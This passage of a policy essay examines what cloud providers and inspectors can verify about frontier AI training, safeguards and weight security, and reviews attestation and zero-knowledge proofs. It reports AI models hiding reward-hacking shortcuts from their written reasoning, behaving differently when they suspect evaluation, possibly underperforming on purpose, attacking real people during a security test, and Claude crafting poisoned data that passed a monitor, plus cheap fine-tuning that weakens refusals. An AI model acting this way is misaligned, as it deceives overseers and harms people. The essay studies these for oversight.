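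Measuring perplexity is about as easy as a test of a model can be, since it needs no virologists or elaborate tools, but someone still has to run the model. Ivanov needed each model's weights from before post-training, texts newer than its training data, and a machine large enough to hold the model. He had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit. A provider has large enough machines, but it normally can't load a customer's weights, and the customer may never release the pre-trained version to anyone.

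### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, since they say the thresholds are meant to select models for closer examination, not to measure danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a threshold as an "initial filter", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute to choose which models need further evaluation.

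Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate it before the model exists and that companies operating the computers may be able to verify it. Neither is true of test results. An early estimate helps a government that wants to examine a model before its release, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using compute thresholds to trigger an audit before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds over capability tests as the main trigger because tests can miss unknown kinds of failure.

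How much a compute threshold's errors matter depends on what the rule requires for models above it. If developers only have to register those models with the government, including a harmless one does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument and adds that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It acknowledges that a rule restricting how companies may deploy a model would need a much more careful basis.

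A filter still has to catch most of the models that deserve examination, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP no longer does. Most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, would have fallen below it. The company had already told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). McCandlish also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which he said had escaped regulation because of this threshold.

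When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it described a compute threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, the threshold already in the EU's AI Act. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened others. At the lower threshold, a provider would flag many more companies, most of them probably harmless.

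The lower threshold will also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year (an assumed rate), it would fall ninefold in two years, and regulators would soon need to lower the threshold again. They cannot keep lowering it forever, because eventually it would cover a large part of the AI industry. Even a low threshold would miss many distilled, fine-tuned and specialised models, because they need so little compute.

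For very large customers, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ makes the provider's job easier. Whether the tenant had passed 10²⁶ depended on the utilisation and number format the provider assumed, but its total was at least 5.8 × 10²⁵ under every assumption in the earlier calculation, so the provider could flag it at the lower threshold without choosing between those assumptions.

Nobody outside the companies can work out how often the filter fails, because most developers keep their training compute secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold over time. This would require compute figures and test results for the same models. Providers could help check the compute figures, but the test results would have to come from the developers or evaluators with access to the models.

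## What infrastructure shows about training practices and safeguards

The remaining two of the government's six questions about the tenant with 30,000 H100s are how it trained its model and what safeguards the model has. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data, but they did not measure what traces particular training practices leave in storage, network traffic or power draw. Estimating those traces requires reasoning from how training works.

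### Choosing and filtering the data

A provider can see how much data a customer stores and when it arrived. Suppose the customer declares, as before, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, the training data would take up about 80 terabytes. The provider could compare this figure with its storage bills and its records of incoming data. If the customer had stored only 10 terabytes, the provider might ask why, although compression or repeated passes over the same text could explain much of the difference.

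The volume of a tenant's data reveals little about its subject matter. A million virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would come to 10 billion tokens, or 40 gigabytes. That is 0.05% of the tenant's data, too little to notice on a storage bill, and the papers would not show up in the power draw either.

Some rules depend on what kind of data a model was trained on. Executive Order 14110 had specific reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and protein sequences. Heim and colleagues suggest it might be useful for providers to check such reports, but a storage system handles a file of protein sequences the same way it handles a file of English prose.

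The provider may learn a little more from records about the files. Storage logs can show when a job read each file, so the provider might notice that the tenant switched to a different set of files near the end of training, when developers often use their best text. Network records may show which outside address a download came from. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to exchange little data with the internet while it is under way, so a job in constant contact with another company's model might stand out, and distillation would be one explanation. However, many developers collect the teacher model's answers before training starts, and those answers then arrive like any other upload.

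Filtering leaves a clearer trace than the choice of sources. To remove dangerous material, a developer typically runs a small model over the whole dataset and discards the documents it flags. If the developer used a filter with one billion parameters, reading 20 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²² operations, at two operations per parameter per token. That is less than 0.1% of the compute for training the main model, but still a substantial job. The provider might see a long inference job that read 80 terabytes from storage and wrote back slightly less.

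A cloud provider that saw a customer filtering training data would not know what the filter removed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, all of which turn a large dataset into a smaller one. A provider might be able to distinguish deduplication, which needs less AI computation, but safety and quality filters can be the same program with different instructions. The customer may also have filtered the data on its own machines before uploading it, in which case the provider would see no filtering. This information therefore usually comes from the developer, as it did for Deep Think.

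### Reinforcement learning

Besides the alternation between generating attempts and updating the weights, reinforcement learning probably leaves two further traces that a provider could look for.

One trace is the repeated copying of the whole model. When separate machines generate the attempts, they need the new weights after each update or every few updates. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the tenant's model would send one terabyte across the network from one group of machines to the other. Ordinary pre-training does not require this copying. The other trace is a large number of conventional processors working alongside the accelerators. Many training tasks require the model to write and run programs or to operate a simulated computer, and accelerators are badly suited to running these programs and simulated computers.

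A provider that saw both could be fairly confident that the customer was using reinforcement learning, and could estimate for how long. It would have much more trouble telling which skills were being trained. According to Google's model card, Deep Think's reinforcement learning drew on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but a model being trained to break into computers would also produce text, run software and receive scores. Simulated networks for hacking practice probably need more machines than a proof checker does, but so do many harmless software engineering exercises.

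### Training objectives, and a mistaken penalty at Google

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase or reduce. In pre-training it is usually the loss, and in reinforcement learning it is the reward. A developer can change the objective by editing a few lines of code, and a small change can greatly change how the model behaves.

Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can often catch a shortcut there because the model mentions it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied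 a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

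Google also looked at a comparable run in which the part of the system that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The size and direction of the effect might differ in other models, since this was a small run and not part of any model that Google released.

A cloud provider's records would hardly have revealed the mistake. A model with 500 billion parameters performs about 10¹⁶ operations to write an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and subtracting a penalty from the reward adds one more. The chips, the rhythm of the updates and the traffic between machines would stay the same, so a workload classifier would give the same label with or without the penalty. This is an inference from the mechanism, not from power or traffic readings from Google's run.

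One possible exception is when another model scores the attempts and must read the reasoning as well as the answer, which gives it more text to process. A provider with very good records might notice that the scoring machines had become busier. But a developer may give the scorer more text for many reasons, and the provider would see the same extra work if Google had told the scorer to reward clear reasoning.

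Google could measure the change because it had both the model's reasoning and its solutions. Someone with only the reasoning who caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have found 88.8% of all its shortcuts at the start of training but only 63.6% at the end.

Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A government might want to require this of all developers, and some safety researchers would probably welcome such a rule. To check compliance, an inspector would need the code that calculates the reward, or samples of reasoning and solutions from different points in training, because chip-hours would not show whether a developer had complied.

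### What a provider can see of each kind of safeguard

Safeguards vary more than training practices in how visible they are, because a provider operates part of one kind itself.

| Safeguard | What the provider sees already | What it could see with the customer's consent | What it still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the weights | A job that might be safety training | The training examples, and the model's answers to harmful requests | Whether refusals withstand attacks that nobody has tried |
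| Filters and monitors around the model | Perhaps a small model running beside the main one, if the customer serves users from the same cloud | The filter's settings and logs, and its response to test requests | How the customer runs the model elsewhere |
| Protection of the weights | Its own premises, networks and staff access; the volume of outgoing data | The customer's access lists and security alerts | Copies held elsewhere, and how carefully the customer's staff behave |
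| Internal controls | When machines started and stopped | Written policies, approvals and test reports | Whether the people in charge took the controls seriously |

The entries on protecting the weights mostly follow from the division of labour that Heim and colleagues describe. The other entries are largely inferences from where each safeguard operates.

### Refusals, and how cheaply fine-tuning can change them

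During post-training, a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. On the provider's machines, this looks like any other post-training, such as teaching the model to write politely. The provider would need the developer's permission to send the model harmful requests and count how many it refuses.

Such a test can give a useful estimate of how often a model answers harmful requests. If testers send 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate for requests of that kind at probably below 0.3%. A popular model that received a million such requests could still answer up to 3,000 of them. The estimate also applies only if real users phrase their requests as the testers did, and attackers look for phrasings that the testers missed.

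The result may also go out of date quickly, because further training can weaken or strengthen refusals. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples made a model misbehave much more widely. A customer might therefore damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

Training that changes a model's safeguards can take very little computation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained small models to reduce ten failings, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200 and would cost about $1 at $2 per chip-hour. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so it can perform at most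 about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations with 16-bit numbers in half an hour.

Those runs made the models safer, but it is reasonable to infer that weakening refusals takes a similar amount of compute, since both adjust existing behaviour with further examples. A larger model would need more, but even a run a thousand times bigger would use less than 0.02% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A half-hour training run on one chip uses about one part in 130 million of the tenant's leased compute. A classifier that examined every machine might label the run as training, but it would give the same label whether the run repaired or damaged the model's refusals. A provider could test the model before and after fine-tuning if the work ran through its own interface, but if it only rented out the cluster, it would need the customer's help.

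### Filters around the model

Filters and monitors operate when people use the model, so the company that hosted the training may never encounter them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, lists safeguards at inference, monitoring after launch, action against accounts that break the rules, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program, in addition to training.

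If the tenant also serves its model from the provider's machines, the provider might detect a second model running alongside it. A monitor with 5 billion parameters that read everything the main model read and wrote would add around 1% to the computation. However, the provider cannot tell from outside whether the second model is a safety filter or a program that sorts easy questions from hard ones to save money.

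With the customer's consent, the provider could find the filter and send it test requests. Google's report assesses safeguards against misuse by whether they cover the dangerous subjects and whether they withstand deliberate attacks. A filter could do well on one and badly on the other, and confirming that it is running would not show the provider how well it does on either. The provider would also need to know whether every user's requests pass through the filter, which depends on settings that the customer can change in minutes.

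### Protection of the weights

A provider can report much more about how well the weights are protected, because it does much of that work itself. According to Heim and colleagues, providers usually secure three layers. They guard the buildings with locks, cameras and staff. They update the hardware's built-in software, dispose of old equipment securely and keep customers' work separate. They also run firewalls and other network defences.

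The customer is responsible for what it controls, including its data, its employees' training and its rules on who may open which files. Larger providers sell or give away tools for these tasks, such as encrypted storage and systems for managing staff permissions. A provider that operates a tool can generally see whether a customer has switched it on, but that doesn't show the customer uses it well. For example, a customer could require special permission to copy the weights and then grant it to 400 people.

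The provider can also vouch for its own employees' behaviour. Heim and colleagues describe internal controls that record which employee accessed a customer's data, when, and with what authorisation. Outside auditors can inspect these controls, and many providers already pay for security audits to handle government or defence data. Heim and colleagues want regulators to set stronger standards for providers that host the most advanced models, partly because attackers have broken into large providers.

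Metering outgoing data gives a provider its most direct evidence of possible theft of model weights. The customer's weights take up one terabyte, enough space for about 250 billion tokens of answers to users. A sudden transfer of that size out of a cluster that normally sends only text would therefore be conspicuous, and the provider could warn the customer within minutes.

A meter records how much data left and where it went, but not whether anyone authorised the transfer. Developers regularly copy their own weights from one cloud to another to serve more users, and also move datasets, logs and saved copies of unfinished models. The customer can usually say at once whether a transfer was legitimate, but a regulator alerted to it without the customer's explanation would have little basis for judging it.

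A 2024 US proposal would have required providers to report on their customers' cybersecurity, including any unauthorised access to model weights. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, replied that providers generally do not have this information because they cannot see into the customer's environment. It added that many contracts forbid providers from looking, and that they lack the technical means to supply some of the details.

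BSA's members had an obvious interest in avoiding the duty, but the objection is sound for many thefts. If a thief logs in with an employee's stolen password, the provider sees an authorised user opening a file. The objection is weaker when the thief breaks in through the provider's own systems, since the provider may find out before the customer does. A reporting duty limited to those systems would cover information the provider has, such as break-ins to its network and improper access by its staff.

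### Internal controls

A provider knows very little about how a customer makes decisions. It may know which accounts can start a job, but not whether a committee approved the job or what the committee read beforehand.

Providers can check some claims about timing, an exception that could matter. Suppose the tenant's policy says that training must stop if the model fails a certain safety test, and the tenant announces that it stopped on 3 May. The provider can check whether the cluster's power draw and network traffic fell that day. If 30,000 chips kept up the same once-a-second cycle of activity, the announcement was probably false or referred to another cluster. If they stopped, the tenant did halt something, but the provider could not tell whether the cause was a failed test or a faulty cable.

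With the customer's consent, the provider could read the policy, the test report and the record of who approved the restart. These documents would show whether the customer had followed its own procedure, but they would be much weaker evidence that anyone had been willing to refuse approval. An inspector would have to interview staff to find that out, and a cloud company is unlikely to be chosen as the inspector.

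### What inspectors with full access could still miss

Even specialists still rarely get full access to a developer's data, code, weights and staff, which might close these gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could not have discovered a problem the report left out unless its text contained signs of it. They expect later reviews to have different terms.

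Governments do not always get access either. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without sending it to the British government's testing body.

Even an inspector with complete access to the tenant's training data could not read it all. At 400 tokens a minute, one person would need about 95,000 years without a break to read 20 trillion tokens. The inspector would have to rely on a program that screens the data for signs of trouble, as developers do.

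In an experiment published in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested how far such a screen can be trusted. They asked Claude to produce examples that would leave a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers do not want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

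The researchers had deliberately given Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often harmful data gets through by accident. It does show that an inspector cannot certify a model from a clean screening result alone, because the harm appears in what the model learns from the documents. The inspector has to test the model as well. The researchers also note that such data can help improve later monitors.

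Testing the model is also difficult because the model may suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, the inspector can't be sure that it would behave as well with real users.

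*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence that models may act on the suspicion that they are being tested, rather than only consider it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of its behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, these readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice that the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on behaviour. A model that suspects a test could become more cautious, or it could take more risks because it believes that nobody will get hurt.

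OpenAI says that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of tests of this type. An inspector with the weights could try to measure this influence, for example by comparing results on versions of the same task that look more and less like a test, and could also use the internal readings. Someone with only the provider's telemetry can do neither, and the comparison requires a good supply of realistic tasks.

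In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The investigators recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

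An inspector can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five is unsafe, that safe models pass a test 99% of the time, and that unsafe models pass 90% of the time because they usually recognise the test. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 20% to about 19%, while a failure raises it to about 71%. A pass would be more informative if models found the test harder to recognise, because fewer unsafe models would pass.

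In a capability test, a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly when it scores low, because it may have held back on purpose. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

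The test result applies only to the weights that the inspector tested, and the tenant could change them in an afternoon. A provider that stores the weights file can record its fingerprint on the day of the test and check later whether the file has changed, without examining the contents. The provider could not tell whether the tenant was by then using a different file on another company's machines to serve users.

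## Proving facts about a model without handing it over

Developers could fill some of the gaps that telemetry leaves by proving facts about their own models. In 2024, Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing might let customers do this without revealing their code or data. Researchers have since built working prototypes that prove a model achieved a given test score or produced a given reply. Proving how a developer trained a large model remains much harder.

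Most of these methods start with a commitment. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and publishes it or gives it to the verifier. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it would change if even one weight did, so the developer can't later substitute a different model without the verifier noticing.

### How attestation works

The hardware behind confidential computing can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to test a model that the tester never sees:

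1. A machine starts a protected environment from software that both sides have agreed on. While the software loads, the hardware measures it, which means computing its fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs this measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer designed to be impossible to extract. The signed statement includes a new public key, and only the protected environment has the matching private key.
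3. The verifier compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the agreed software and checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.
4. If both are correct, the developer encrypts its weights so that only this environment can decrypt them. The auditor does the same with its test.
5. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a second signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the test questions.

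The agreed software can be public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm it has the right fingerprint and does nothing except run the test.

### A worked example

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on AWS with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions from the MMLU exam. The model stood in for a secret one whose developer must prove its score to a regulator. It is too large to run in the protected environment, so one environment first compresses it to 4 bits per weight and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the full and compressed versions. Another environment loads the compressed version, runs the 500 questions and signs a statement that these weights, with this program and these questions, scored 51.4%. A public log stores both statements.

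The regulator now has good evidence that those weights produced the score, although it has never had access to them. The developer has not seen the questions, so it could not have trained the model to answer them, and the cloud provider's staff have seen neither the weights nor the questions. With only 500 questions, the usual margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, and the signature does not reduce it.

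The prototype was slow and expensive because AWS's protected environments ran on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues list prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the protected environment and $0.12 on the GPU, which makes the protected environment about 48 times as expensive. Their own figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an unprotected CPU. They expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

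It is less clear whether the method works for the largest models. Ansari, relying on an earlier source, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested it would add this in its next generation. The weights of the tenant's model alone would fill the 80-gigabyte memories of 13 H100s.

The verifier also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In this prototype, AWS was both the manufacturer and the cloud provider, so the result would not reassure a regulator that distrusted AWS. The developer could repeat the test on other manufacturers' hardware and let each party choose which result to believe, but then a flaw in any one system could leak the weights.

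Researchers have broken some hardware protections, and chipmakers have issued firmware updates for some of the flaws. The attestation measurement covers the firmware, so a verifier can reject a machine that lacks an update. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, describes hardware attestation as "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

### Rerunning parts of the training

A developer could prove how it trained a model by keeping a log that a verifier can partly recompute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a fingerprint of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip could demand the transcript of the run that produced it.

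The inspector would need to examine only a sample of the chips, because a large training run leaves fingerprints on many of them. Shavit calculates that for a company with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a chip used in a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a version that needs no new firmware. It uses checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers already save during training. The verifier receives the checkpoints, data and code, and can check in several ways whether they match.

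A dishonest developer might invent a false training history that ends in the real weights. One defense is to check the order of the data. The training program must derive its starting weights and the order of its examples from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing even one character would produce a completely different order that no longer matches the checkpoints.

Another check uses the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. If the log shows that the model trained on certain documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, it should predict those documents better at the tenth. The verifier can look for this improvement in a 1% sample of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks use 1.3% of the original training compute. For the tenant's declared run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would cost about $1.3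 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 34% utilisation.

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed in the log and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance each moved from the starting checkpoint

The error for an honest segment should be small but will rarely be zero. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU calculations, explains that the same computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if it schedules the operations differently. The verifier therefore has to decide how large an error to accept.

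Rerunning a segment of training takes as much compute as it did the first time, so the verifier can rerun only a few. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training of scientific models, the verifier draws segments at random after the developer has committed to all of them. Rerunning 45 random segments would catch at least one false segment about 90% of the time if 5% of all segments were false, but only about 4% of the time if one in 1,000 were.

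Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and also analysed published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. In one experiment, they added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of 18 segments. The memorisation check missed the code because a verifier can test only for documents it knows about, but rerunning the segment revealed it. The method still misses small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

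The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates training examples as it learns and the developer can't fix their order in advance. For a model trained heavily this way, a log that stopped at the end of pre-training would leave out much of its training history.

The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and weights, which defeats much of the purpose of proving facts without handing the model over. Shavit suggests doing the reruns on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspector would receive only fingerprints outside that cluster. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that rival states would both trust "a tall order". It might be easier to arrange between a company and its own government.

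### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain reply to a prompt. The verifier wouldn't need to see the weights or trust special hardware.

These proofs work because a calculation can be much easier to check than to do. Suppose someone claims to have multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier can multiply a random list of 1,000 numbers by the claimed answer, then multiply the same list by the first original matrix and the result by the second, and check that the two final results match. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost never pass if the verifier picks the numbers from a large enough range. Proof systems extend this idea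 to the calculations in every layer of a model and add steps that hide the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs for large language models have become considerably faster. In late 2025, *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a server is running the model it claims, called them impractical. It cited an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, took 92.5 seconds on a single GPU to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of 4,096 tokens. The proof took at least 41 times as long as computing the tokens, but it cost 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the answers to a 500-question test would cost about $32 if each question and answer together took 4,096 tokens.

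However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that does hide the weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it multiplies the cost of inference by 70 to 95. Solberg, who compares FlashProve with his own system, reports that it handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token of the reply, but users can have every token checked against a looser standard.

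Both systems prove statements about a slightly altered model. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies between machines, so the developer must first convert the model to exact integer arithmetic. In one of Solberg's tests, the converted model's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The effect on test scores seems to be small. For two other models, each converted version's MMLU score was within 1.6 points of the original's.

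A developer can also prove a test result this way. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't train the model on that text. It then proves how well the committed model predicts the text. Proving this for 512 tokens took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the main operations the researchers measured. The method could be used to prove a model's perplexity, but not that the developer hadn't deliberately worsened it.

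zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how the model was trained, despite the "proof of training" in its full title. Liang and colleagues chose this approach because proving every training step takes far too much computation. They cite a system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and each step of a language model would probably take longer.

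| Method | What the developer can prove | Cost | Largest model tested | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in protected hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | These weights got this score on this test | About 48 times GPU inference in the prototype | 8 billion parameters, compressed | The hardware's manufacturer |
| Partly recomputed log (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data probably produced these weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns | 1 billion parameters | Statistical tests without a mathematical guarantee; the developer must trust the verifier with its secrets |
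| Proof of a reply (Solberg; Anthropic) | The committed model produced this output | 41–95 times ordinary inference | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model got this result on text chosen afterwards | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion parameters | The same |

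### Is the tested model the one in use?

Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in protected hardware too, to stop a developer from testing one set of weights and serving another. The serving environment compares the fingerprint of its weights with the one in the public log before it accepts any prompts, and stops if they differ. Fine-tuning the model after the test would change the fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

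This would be expensive for a popular service. Proving every reply cryptographically would cost even more, though a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. *DiFR* proposes checking statistically whether replies fit the claimed model, which gives weaker assurance than a proof.

Compressing a model and converting it to integers can also change its test results. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, 7.5 points more than the compressed version. They attribute the gap to differences in precision and in how much text the model could take in at once. The signed link between the two versions proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. If a test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a regulator should insist on testing the version that people will use.

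Users also encounter the filters and instructions that a developer puts around its model. The developer could include these in the measured software so that the attestation covers them. A regulator would learn much more from this than from telemetry. But the attestation would apply only to that service, and the developer could run another copy of the weights elsewhere without the filters.

### Did any other training take place?

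A valid log of one training run doesn't rule out others, so the verifier would still have to account for the tenant's remaining chip-hours. At 34% utilisation, the declared run would take about 50 million of the 64.8 million chip-hours, and the other 15 million or so could have been enough to train a large model.

The verifier also has to know which chips exist, so Shavit adds a registry that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its owner. When he wrote in 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and he accepts that training on such chips might go undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a rule that every model used for large-scale inference must have a declared training history. Under this rule, a developer would find it hard to offer a secretly trained model to the public but could still use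 it on a smaller scale.

### Is the test any good?

Attestation guarantees that a test ran as agreed, but a badly designed test can still give a misleading score. In the worked example, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU when answers the test program couldn't read were counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were excluded. Schnabl and colleagues cite a published score of 66.7% for the uncompressed model, which was shown five solved examples before each question. Attestation could have certified any of these scores. For a dangerous skill, the regulator would want the highest score that good elicitation can produce.

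Multiple-choice tests are easy to run on protected hardware because a program can mark them. Tests that need a virologist to judge long answers, or in which the model attacks a large simulated network for several days, are harder to run there. The developer might also object to testers examining individual answers, since these could reveal more about the model than a single score does. Attestation also doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if the security problems are solved, evaluators may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems.

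Someone also has to decide what score is acceptable. In Schnabl and colleagues' test of harmful conversations, the compressed model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases. An attestation can establish that figure beyond reasonable doubt, but whether 2.4% is low enough depends on what the outputs were and who would use the model.

### Who could be the verifier

Almost anyone can check a signature or a cryptographic proof. Sable's proofs, for instance, take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. A compute provider could therefore check a customer's signed test result and pass it on to a government without access to the weights. It would be vouching only for the signature, not for the quality of the test. Choosing the test is better left to a specialist evaluator or a government institute.

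Rerunning training limits who can verify a model, because the verifier needs chips that can reproduce the original work. Choi and colleagues note that reproducing it may be impossible if the developer used specialised or proprietary hardware. The provider that hosted the run has the right chips, but it may be the developer's competitor. A government could rent the chips from the provider and bring its own inspectors. Shavit imagines a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, handling verification between countries. He estimates that about 230 inspectors could detect runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year.

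The developer has to take part, whoever the verifier is. It must commit to its weights, load them into the protected environment or compute the proofs, and keep the training log. A provider can't do any of this from outside, especially if the developer holds the encryption keys. Some developers may volunteer to win their own customers' trust. Anthropic presents FlashProve partly as a way for users to confirm that an intermediary hasn't secretly replaced the model they asked for. But developers have little reason to prove results that would embarrass them.

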